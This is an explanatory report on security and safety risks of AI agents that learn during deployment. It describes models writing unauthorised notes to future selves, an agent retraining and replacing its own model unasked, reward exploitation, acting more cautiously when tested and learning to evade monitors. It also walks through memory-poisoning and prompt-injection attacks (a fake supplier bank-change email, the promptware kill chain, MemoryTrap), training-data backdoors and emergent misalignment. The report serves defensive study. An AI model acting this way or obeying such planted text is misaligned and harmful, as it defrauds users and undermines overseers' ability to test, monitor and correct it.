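In mid-April, Marlow sends a genuine invoice for $2,400. The assistant searches its notes, finds the attacker's account number and pays. The company's policy allows a payment only if the account matches the one on record for the supplier, but the assistant keeps that record. It then records in a second note that it paid Marlow's April invoice to the new account without problems.

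The traces now include a bank transfer and a note based on the assistant's own experience. The first person to notice will probably be someone at Marlow who is still waiting for the money in May. The company then has to find every note that depends on the false one and ask the bank to recover the payment.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an attack reaches an agent's memory. Their agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and worked through a sequence of tasks, each in a new session. The attacker's text appeared once, in a tool result during the first session. The researchers compared five open-source memory systems and had another model revise the attacker's text to suit each one.

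| Memory system | Runs that stored the poison (%) | Later tasks that retrieved it (%) | Later tasks affected (%) | Runs affected at least once (%) | Runs affected, with a long history (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9 | 93.4 | 44.0 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Graphiti | 100.0 | 30.6 | 9.3 | 30.1 | 12.9 |
| Letta | 95.7 | 72.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 77.4 | 71.7 | 21.0 | 39.8 | 21.8 |
| Memora | 98.9 | 92.8 | 29.8 | 66.7 | 45.2 |

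In the last column, the agent began with about 50 earlier conversations in memory and switched between four kinds of work. Both changes made the attack harder, because the poison competed with more memories and was often irrelevant to the task. An assistant with many stored memories may therefore have some protection, though the attack still affected 45% of runs with Memora.

All five systems usually stored the poison, so the differences between them came mostly from what they did with it afterwards. Graphiti keeps complete records but returns short facts extracted from them. In one banking run with unrevised poison, the record contained the attacker's text word for word, but the extracted facts left it out.

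With Mem0, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 9.7% of the sessions in which it first encountered the revised poison, but in 39.8% of runs it did so at least once in a later session. A prompt injection test that stops after one session would miss most of the successful attacks.

The poison also spread, because an agent that acts on a false note may write a new note that repeats the falsehood. With A-MEM, 63% of the later tasks that retrieved poison retrieved entries that the agent had written or changed afterwards, with or without the original entries. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching notes can make an attacker's instruction look like established practice. In the office, deleting the March note would leave the April one, which looks more trustworthy because it records a payment that went through.

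Ding and colleagues therefore want a system that deletes a record to also delete everything derived from it. They describe the rarest capability in the systems they surveyed as rollback, which means undoing both a stored item and its effects.

### Promptware and MemoryTrap

The Marlow fraud needed little more than a false note, but an attacker can also use memory as one step in a longer attack. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that "prompt injection" has become too narrow a name for such attacks. They propose "promptware" for text, images or audio that behave like malware by exploiting the language model in an application. They divide an attack into seven steps:

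1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's context through a prompt injection.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak gets the model to do something that its training or instructions forbid.
3. Reconnaissance: the injected text has the model find out which files and tools it can reach.
4. Persistence: the text survives beyond the current session.
5. Command and control: the agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
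6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or programs.
7. Actions on objective: the agent steals data, sends money or does whatever else the attacker wanted.

Attackers can skip steps, and the Marlow email used only the first, fourth and last. Persistence matters most for the fifth step, since an attacker can't keep control of an agent that starts each session blank. In an October 2024 demonstration, researchers stored instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly check a public web page for new commands. They could then change what it did without another injection.

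Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. In the first, text such as the Marlow email can sit in the mailbox for months and take effect only when a search brings it up. In the second, the scaffold loads text such as a note at the start of every session, so it affects all of them, whatever the user asks. By their classification, none of the three attacks from 2023 persisted in any form, compared with 5 of the 12 from 2024 and 12 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026.

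The trend is striking, but it may partly reflect what researchers were looking for, because the team chose the cases and many are researchers' demonstrations. The team also defines persistence broadly, counting EchoLeak because the hostile email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it. The practical advice to defenders doesn't depend on these counts. The Berkman Klein Center's *promptware kill chain* (2026) summarises it as assuming that some injections will get in and concentrating on stopping the later steps, including persistence.

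Researchers at Cisco found a way to poison Claude Code's memory so that the effects reached every project on a computer and survived a restart. One of the researchers describes the flaw, called MemoryTrap, in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*.

In the demonstration, a user asked Claude Code to set up a downloaded project and approved its offer to install the packages the project needed. The installation ran a hidden script that rewrote the agent's memory files and some of its settings. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of a memory file into its system prompt, so the model treated the planted text as rules. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to keep the key to an outside service, it recommended a source file that everyone working on the project could see, and gave no warning.

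Anthropic changed Claude Code in version 2.1.50 so that memories no longer enter the system prompt. It also told Cisco that it treats anything running with the user's permissions as trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install. This is reasonable, since a malicious script could have stolen files without touching the agent's memory. But a user who deleted the suspicious project would have left the poisoned memory in place, because the script had stored it elsewhere on the computer. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco's Idan Habler explains that one poisoned memory can also spread to other users and to an agent's helper agents.

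### Keeping track of where a note came from

The simplest defence is to tell the agent not to store memories that outside text asks it to store. Pulipaka and colleagues used the prompt optimizer GEPA to improve such an instruction. The improved instruction reduced the share of false memories that Kimi K2.6 stored from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to it raised the share to 64.6%. With the same instruction, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored 0% even under adapted attacks, so how well this defence works depends heavily on the model.

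Screening the text of each new memory has a more basic weakness, which is that a filter can't recognise a plausible false statement unless it already has the correct information, and then the assistant wouldn't need the memory. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added plain false statements to an assistant's memory, such as a wrong number of Spotify playlists. The statements contained no instructions and were worded like the questions the user would later ask. Although they made up only 1.2% of the memory, they reduced the assistant's accuracy on a standard memory test from 85% to 30%. The system's filters had caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in another test, but they let through all 360 false statements.

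Using a model to rate how trustworthy each memory is has a similar problem. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), a filter of this kind running on Gemini 2.0 Flash failed to distinguish confident true entries from confident malicious ones.

A scaffold can instead judge a note by its source. When it saves the line about Marlow, it attaches a label recording that the information came from an outside email. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) combines this with a score for the content:

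trust = min(trust in the source, trust in the content)

A confident tone can raise the second score, but the note's trust never exceeds the source score. If an outside email has a source score of 0.2, the note's trust is at most 0.2, however convincing the email is. Anything derived from the note, including the April note about the payment, has to inherit its label, as in CaMeL.

The label is most easily lost when the assistant summarises. The assistant wrote the March note itself, so a scaffold that records only each note's author would list the company's own assistant as the source. Karunanidhi describes work by Louck that treats this as a kind of laundering. An attacker can also launder a claim by getting a trusted tool to repeat it, or by planting several sources that appear to confirm one another. Louck proves that a defence based only on a note's content or derivation history cannot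 be sound against these tricks. The system has to fix a note's origin when it first writes the note, and should trust the note more only after real corroboration.

A strict scaffold could give each note the lowest trust level of anything in the context when the assistant wrote it. This would stop the Marlow note from gaining authority. But the assistant reads outside email in almost every session, so nearly all its notes would soon be untrusted, including one that records the bookkeeper's own instructions from the same morning. To avoid this, the scaffold could process the bookkeeper's messages in a separate model call that contains no email, though the assistant would then miss some connections between the messages and the email.

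Even accurate labels are hard to use well. Karunanidhi's system ranked memories by a weighted sum:

score = a × similarity to the question + b × trust in the source

With this formula, a trusted memory outranks an untrusted one only if the untrusted one leads in similarity by less than (b/a) × (difference in trust). With the system's original settings, this limit was 0.175. The false memories led by 0.32 because their wording was close to that of the questions, and the defence made no measurable difference.

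When most of the untrusted memories were harmless, raising b increased accuracy from 32% to 70%. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the ranking excluded every memory that contained a correct answer, for all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi concludes that no value of b works in both situations. He proposes reserving a fixed number of places for each kind of source, but has not built this version. The negative result is fairly convincing because he was testing his own system.

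The office resembles the last test, because most of what the assistant needs to know about clients and suppliers arrives by email. Limiting how the assistant can use an untrusted note therefore seems better than hiding the note. The assistant could use the Marlow note to tell the bookkeeper that Marlow may have changed banks, while the scaffold blocks any payment that uses a value with the note's untrusted label. The bookkeeper would then call Marlow on a number the company already had. This extends the idea behind CaMeL's policies from one session to a year of notes.

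### From log to weights

The April payment drew no complaint that day, so the company's training program counts it as good work and adds it to the nightly training data. The log still contains the false account number, so an engineer who knew what to look for could find the example there, but nobody could find it by reading the weights.

Suppose Marlow asks for its money in May, and the company deletes the email and both notes. The assistant might still produce the attacker's account number from its weights. It might also have learned a broader habit of accepting new bank details without a phone call, which searching for the number would not reveal. To be reasonably sure of removing both the number and the habit, the company has to restore a checkpoint from before the payment, remove the bad examples from the logs and repeat the later training.

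One example may well be too few to have any such effect. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned examples it takes to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included poisoned documents, which were meant to make the models produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase.

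About 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the number of documents needed stays roughly constant, a larger training set gives little protection. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

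The same team found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when they fine-tuned already-trained models. This is closer to nightly updates, but the figure of 250 documents doesn't transfer directly. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and the office assistant reads 50,000 a day, so it would need more than eight working days to read them all. An attacker who sent them all at once would probably attract attention. Sending one a day for a working year would be much less conspicuous, but later training might overwrite the effect of the early ones. If the company replays old logs to prevent forgetting, however, it also trains the model on the poisoned documents again.

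The training method also matters. If the assistant learns to predict everything in its logs, it trains directly on the attacker's words. With reinforcement learning, the email has an effect only if it changes what the assistant does and the result still earns a good score. The April payment would meet both conditions until Marlow complained. Self-distillation from written feedback doesn't have even this check against a false correction.

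The gibberish backdoor was also chosen because it was easy to measure, and a fraudster would have no use for it. A false account number needs no secret trigger, since any request to pay Marlow could make the agent use it, but researchers would have to test separately how many examples it takes to teach the model one. Nightly updates are riskier in one respect, because they could be in use the next morning, whereas after pretraining a developer has months of further training and testing in which it might weaken or discover a backdoor.

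Attackers can also influence training without supplying any documents. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn from users' ratings. A single user prompted a model to give a mixture of false and ordinary answers, then rated them to favour the false ones. After training on these ratings, the model was more likely to give the false answers to other people, who hadn't used the attacker's prompts. The researchers used this method to insert invented facts, insecure programming habits and fake financial news.

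This matters for any system that treats reactions as rewards. Cursor has so many users that one dishonest user contributes very little of the data. The pretraining results are a reason not to rely only on other users' data to dilute an attack, though nobody has shown that they apply to reinforcement learning on live feedback. The office has far less data to dilute an attack. If its training program counts a friendly reply as a sign of good work, the attacker can thank the assistant for updating Marlow's account, and the program will reward the update.

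### Would a learning agent be safer?

A bookkeeper who has paid a fraudster because of a false change of bank details is unlikely to do it again. A model with fixed weights would make the same mistake next month unless somebody wrote it a note. An agent that learned from the Marlow fraud could start phoning suppliers before changing their records, without waiting for the developer to find a similar attack and release a new checkpoint. It could also learn things about this office that no developer could teach it, such as that Marlow never writes about payments on a Sunday. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that Sonnet 4.6 carried out far fewer unauthorised requests once it had a history with the sender, which supports this view.

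To learn from an attack, an agent has to know that it was one. If the agent recognises a hostile email, it already has the skill that training on that email would teach, although practice might make it more reliable. If it misses the attack and makes the payment the email asked for, the log records a routine payment and training reinforces the mistake. The most useful examples for defence are therefore the most likely to be mislabelled. Developers who train against their own attackers, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, avoid this problem because they know which emails are hostile.

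An agent that learns more readily also gives attackers more chances. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six kinds of memory poisoning, which succeeded 50.46% of the time on average, and found that they succeeded more often when an agent read and wrote its memory more aggressively. A more suspicious agent may discard instructions it should keep, as when Sonnet 5 deleted a legitimate standing instruction because it resembled an injection. An attacker could exploit this suspicion by sending obvious fakes in Marlow's name until the assistant stopped trusting Marlow's real invoices.

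These risks apply to both notes and weights, but damage to weights is harder to repair because a training step mixes the bookkeeper's corrections with the attacker's claims without marking which changes came from which source. Even without an attacker, the weights of an agent that keeps training can drift in ways that are hard to spot.

On this evidence, learning seems likely to help when it relies on something the attacker does not control, such as a call from Marlow or a payment that the bank rejects, and to hurt when strangers supply the facts or the feedback. The company could therefore keep outside claims in labelled notes, wait long enough for complaints to arrive, and train only on cases that somebody has checked. With invoices due in 30 days, the assistant would learn from April's payments in late May at the earliest, and much of the information in its logs would go unused.

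## How can an agent that keeps changing be tested and corrected?

Even if the company trains its office assistant only on cases that somebody has checked, the assistant's weights in June will differ from the ones its developer tested before release, so nobody will know whether the old test results still apply.

### What a safety test assumes

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and then release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that the tests depend heavily on the freezing. With frozen weights, testers examine the same model that people go on to use, so the results stay valid until the next version.

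The Initiative gives the example of CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write malware, has little knowledge of how to exploit software flaws and passes its tests. It then learns for six months from which of its suggestions users accept or reject. Some users are security researchers with good reasons to discuss software flaws, so CodeBot gains more knowledge of how to exploit them than it had when it was tested. Other users, most of them also with good reasons, object when it refuses a request. If the updates favour whatever satisfies users, CodeBot learns to give in more easily, even though nobody has attacked it. It could also learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and be more cautious during tests than in ordinary use.

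A developer can test the agent again after each update, but the Initiative worries that a model that never stops learning would also learn from the tests. The developer can avoid this by testing a frozen copy and keeping the test records out of the training data. Cursor's coding model changes every five hours, but each checkpoint stays the same while people use it, so testers always have a fixed model to test. A model that changes its weights during every conversation is much harder to test, because each user soon has a different version.

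In a 2025 keynote talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan noted that many of the methods used to make models safe, including reinforcement learning from feedback, also assume a single fixed model. Developers do this training before release, and it costs too much to repeat after every small update.

The Initiative treats an agent's memory as a separate and easier case, because someone can delete a harmful stored document. But experiments on agents with fixed weights have found that stored notes can also make a safety test out of date.

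### Harmless training and harmless notes

Ordinary training can weaken a model's refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on standard collections of everyday requests and helpful answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small Llama 2 model. Adding 250 safety examples to the training data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did not reduce it further.

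The models may have forgotten their safety training, or they may have learned from thousands of helpful answers to help with everything. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in models that set themselves coding problems and learned from solving them. Two 7-billion-parameter models, tested every 10 steps during 200 steps of training, tended to answer harmful requests less safely as training went on. Extra safety training afterwards raised one such model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

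Notes can have the same effect. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent fix software bugs over three rounds and write down the strategies that worked. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without these notes and 54.4% with them. Telling it to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ruled out longer context as the main cause of this, although models do get less reliable as their input grows. The agents in the study did harmless tasks on websites and kept lessons from them. In a browser test, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests without the lessons and 51% with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17% to 22%. When extra instructions of the same length replaced the lessons, the rates were 38% for GPT-4o and 17% for Claude. The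 lessons described how to complete tasks but not when to refuse. When agents also stored examples of refusals, they became safer but turned down more harmless requests.

The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues ran an agent through 100 rounds of simulated customer service and tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as a way to get good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed, although the test at round 50 had given no warning.

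Even rearranging an agent's steps can make it less safe. In another of their experiments, a program searched for the arrangement that solved the most coding problems, and selected one in which the agent writes three answers and combines them. The agent's refusal rate for requests for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, even when the detail made it more dangerous.

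Comparing an agent before and after an update doesn't show which failures the update caused. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore paired each updating agent with a copy that never updated. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to simulated emails, calendars, and health and financial records. After early tasks, the updating agent could rewrite its standing instructions, memory procedures or tools. Both agents then did new tasks that they could complete without breaking any safety rule.

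The updating agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), and their twins failed none. This exaggerates the difference, because a program had revised the tasks to find ones that only the updating agent failed. Across all the versions the program tried, updating agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and their twins failed 833 (24%). Even these versions came from a search for failures, so the gap in ordinary work may be smaller. The updating agents also completed more of the 720 tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7% for their twins.

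Failures were most common when agents rewrote their tools. One agent created a tool that removed private details only when asked. The office assistant could make the same mistake in a script that exports client records, and every later task that used the script would repeat it.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Training a model on bad answers in one field can make it behave badly in others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws. The models began to give toxic answers to general questions. This did not happen when the training data presented the flawed code as educational.

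In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, one of the models trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. One pattern was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. The likely explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes it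 behave more like the characters who would give such advice, even in other situations.

Mild misalignment appeared only when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code examples were bad. An office's logs would probably not contain that many errors unless the assistant had a systematic fault that nobody reported. But the internal pattern was already more active when only 5% of the data was bad and the models still scored zero on tests of misaligned behaviour.

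This supports the Oxford Initiative's proposal to monitor the mechanisms inside a model as well as its answers. The Initiative expects such checks to require fewer resources than testing thousands of prompts and to give earlier warning. But Wang and colleagues already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, and a new kind of drift might involve a pattern that nobody has identified.

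In another experiment, models trained to cheat on coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly misaligned. This matters for live training, where Cursor has already caught its model exploiting the reward. Emergent misalignment was still easy to produce in late 2026. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models gave misaligned answers to 26.8% of unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on medicine, 27.3% after sport and 34.5% after finance.

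### Could an agent's goals change?

In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of LessWrong posts, Subramani and Arike consider what may happen as agents become much better learners. Today, a developer chooses the training data and can finish with safety training. An agent that learns at work trains on whatever its job provides, so the developer loses control over what it generalises from. Subramani and Arike compare this to people whose jobs change them, such as a salesperson who becomes more manipulative.

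Subramani and Arike also expect agents to reflect on their goals. Suppose the office assistant has instructions to be open with clients and to keep suppliers' prices private. When these conflict, it might invent a simpler principle that covers both, save it, and later apply it where nobody intended. They compare this to a person who turns ordinary moral views into a single theory and then accepts terrible conclusions because the theory implies them.

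They acknowledge that other researchers disagree. An agent has to question its intermediate goals to plan well, because some will be mistakes, but that doesn't mean it will question its basic instructions. The argument rests mostly on reasoning about future agents, whereas the fine-tuning experiments directly support the concern about training data.

Shared memory could spread a changed trait from one copy of an agent to the others. Alex Mallen expects that the values most likely to spread are those that make an agent want influence over future copies. Popular AI (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* that OpenAI found some models in training writing unauthorised instructions into summaries they would later read.

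Learning after release could also undo earlier precautions. While working, the agent could learn dangerous material that its developer had removed from the original training data. If the agent learns from a monitor's decisions, it could learn to evade the monitor. Subramani and Arike suggest not updating the agent on any output that the monitor rejects.

Realistic tests also get harder to build. A tester can fill an agent's memory with invented notes, but would struggle to reproduce months of work in which each event led to the next.

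Subramani and Arike also see benefits in agents that keep learning. If an agent keeps its memories in readable text, a monitor can check what it has learned as well as what it does. Developers could correct a fault within days by training on the case that revealed it. An honest agent that remembered its past work could also explain its decisions better. Most of the risks are smaller when people can read the updates and the developer limits how far the agent can move from its tested version. Subramani and Arike find it plausible that companies will keep agents with unlimited, unreadable updates mostly for internal use and release tested snapshots. But they are unsure how likely this is, and the scenario assumes that competition doesn't push companies to release those agents instead.

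### An update procedure

Suppose the supplier of the office assistant serves 2,000 companies that have agreed to share some training data. It could update the shared weights once a week as follows:

1. **Collect.** The scaffold records each task, its outcome, the model version and the notes in use. The supplier waits long enough for complaints to arrive.
2. **Filter by origin.** The supplier removes private data and any case that depended on an outsider's claim, unless somebody has confirmed the claim. Reviewers also look for repeated mistakes in what remains.
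3. **Train a candidate.** Training starts from a copy of the current checkpoint and mixes in old tasks and examples of correct refusals. Customers continue to use the current version.
4. **Test old skills and safety.** Testers freeze the candidate and give it tasks that never appear in training, including letters in French, harmful requests and emails with injected instructions. They run these tests with and without a typical set of notes and tools.
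5. **Release to a few users.** Twenty companies use the candidate for a week, with human approval for risky actions.
6. **Monitor.** The supplier compares their complaints, refusals and blocked payments with those of the other companies.
7. **Roll back.** If the candidate does worse, the supplier restores the previous checkpoint. It also restores or checks any notes, tools and permissions the candidate changed, since a faulty version may have left faulty notes behind.

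Testers should compare each candidate version with the original release as well as with last week's version. Suppose the supplier ignores falls of up to 0.2 percentage points in the refusal rate because they could be chance. If every weekly update lowers the rate by that much, it will have fallen by about 10 points after a year, and the supplier will have ignored every fall. The Oxford Initiative proposes limits on drift for this reason, with automatic retesting when a model moves too far from the version that testers approved.

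Safety tests also cannot replace the filter. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the most harmful kind of answer to only 4.2% of harmful requests in a plain test, but to 63.3% when they added three secret words to the requests.

A small release catches common faults better than rare ones. If each of the 20 companies sends 40 emails a day, together they send 4,000 in a five-day week. A fault that affects one email in 1,000 has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in that week, but a fault that affects one in 20,000 has only an 18% chance. The rarer fault would still affect about 20 emails a week once all 2,000 companies had the update.

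Das and colleagues tested a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning before its answer goes out. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. At those rates, if 10 of every 1,000 answers were harmful, it would catch about seven and wrongly flag about 96 safe ones. It caught around 90% of harmful answers caused by changes to instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those caused by changes to tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool's code.

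The agent should not be able to carry out its own updates. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reports that a coding agent assigned routine maintenance retrained and replaced the model it ran on without being told to. The paper recommends controls on both changing a model and approving the result.

### How often should the weights change?

More frequent updates leave less time for tests. Suppose 1% of the current version's answers are harmful, and the supplier wants to know whether a candidate has doubled that rate. A standard formula for the number of test tasks each version needs is

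n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02, n is about 2,300. If each task takes an agent ten minutes, testing one candidate takes about 383 hours of agent time. With 100 copies running at once, the test finishes in just under four hours.

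On a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, that leaves little more than an hour for collecting data and training, unless the supplier overlaps the cycles. The supplier would release about 1,750 versions a year and need some 670,000 hours of agent time to test them, compared with 20,000 hours for weekly updates. A one-week trial would not fit, because 33 newer versions would come out before it ended. The supplier would have to rely on short tests and discover problems that take longer to appear after release.

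How much it would gain depends on how soon it learns whether the assistant did well:

average delay = time to confirm the outcome + half the time between updates + time for tests

For invoices due in 30 days, weekly updates with a one-week trial give an average delay of about 40 days. Updating every five hours, with four hours of tests, reduces the delay to about 30 days. Cursor's users usually react within an hour, so the same change would reduce its delay from more than ten days to less than eight hours. Frequent updates therefore make much more sense for a coding model than for an office assistant. If a client changes its address, the office can record that in a note the same day without changing the weights.

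### Correcting notes and correcting weights

Suppose the assistant learns in March to waive the late fee for any client who complains, because clients then send friendly replies. The bookkeeper notices in June. If the lesson is in a note, she might need an hour to delete it and any notes based on it, then test the assistant on a few old complaints.

If the lesson is in the weights, the company has to restore an earlier checkpoint and repeat the later training. Leaving out the March examples may not be enough, because the faulty assistant also produced the logs from April to June, which show it habitually waiving fees. Somebody would have to review those cases too.

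Training the assistant to stop takes less work and sometimes works well. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that retraining on 120 examples of secure code stopped a model trained on insecure code from giving misaligned answers in the company's test. Correct health advice worked almost as well. But Wang and colleagues found that the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. A short correction can therefore remove the general misalignment but leave part of the original fault. After a repair, the company should test how the assistant handles late fees as well as whether it refuses harmful requests.

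The Oxford Initiative compares correcting weights to brain surgery and notes that nobody can reliably remove a harmful pattern from them. This is a good reason to use training for general skills and to keep client rules, permissions and safety limits in readable text or in the scaffold, where people can correct them directly. Subramani and Arike also recommend research into keeping safety-critical updates in text. But notes can weaken refusals too, so the company should retest the assistant after a large change to its notes.

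### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, partly so that suppliers can deal sooner with risks from systems that continue to learn. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, lending and education, and some in regulated products. Article 15 will also require suppliers to design high-risk systems that continue to learn in a way that reduces the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A hiring system that learned from its own past rankings could have this problem.

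Before sale, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes from continued learning that the supplier determined in advance and described in the technical documentation for the first assessment. A supplier could therefore set out its update procedure and the limits on drift at the start. But predicting what an agent will learn from years of varied office work would be much harder, and unexpected changes could require a new assessment.

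These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in its text. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An assistant that only writes invoices would probably not count as high-risk, but it could if the company also used it to rank job applicants.
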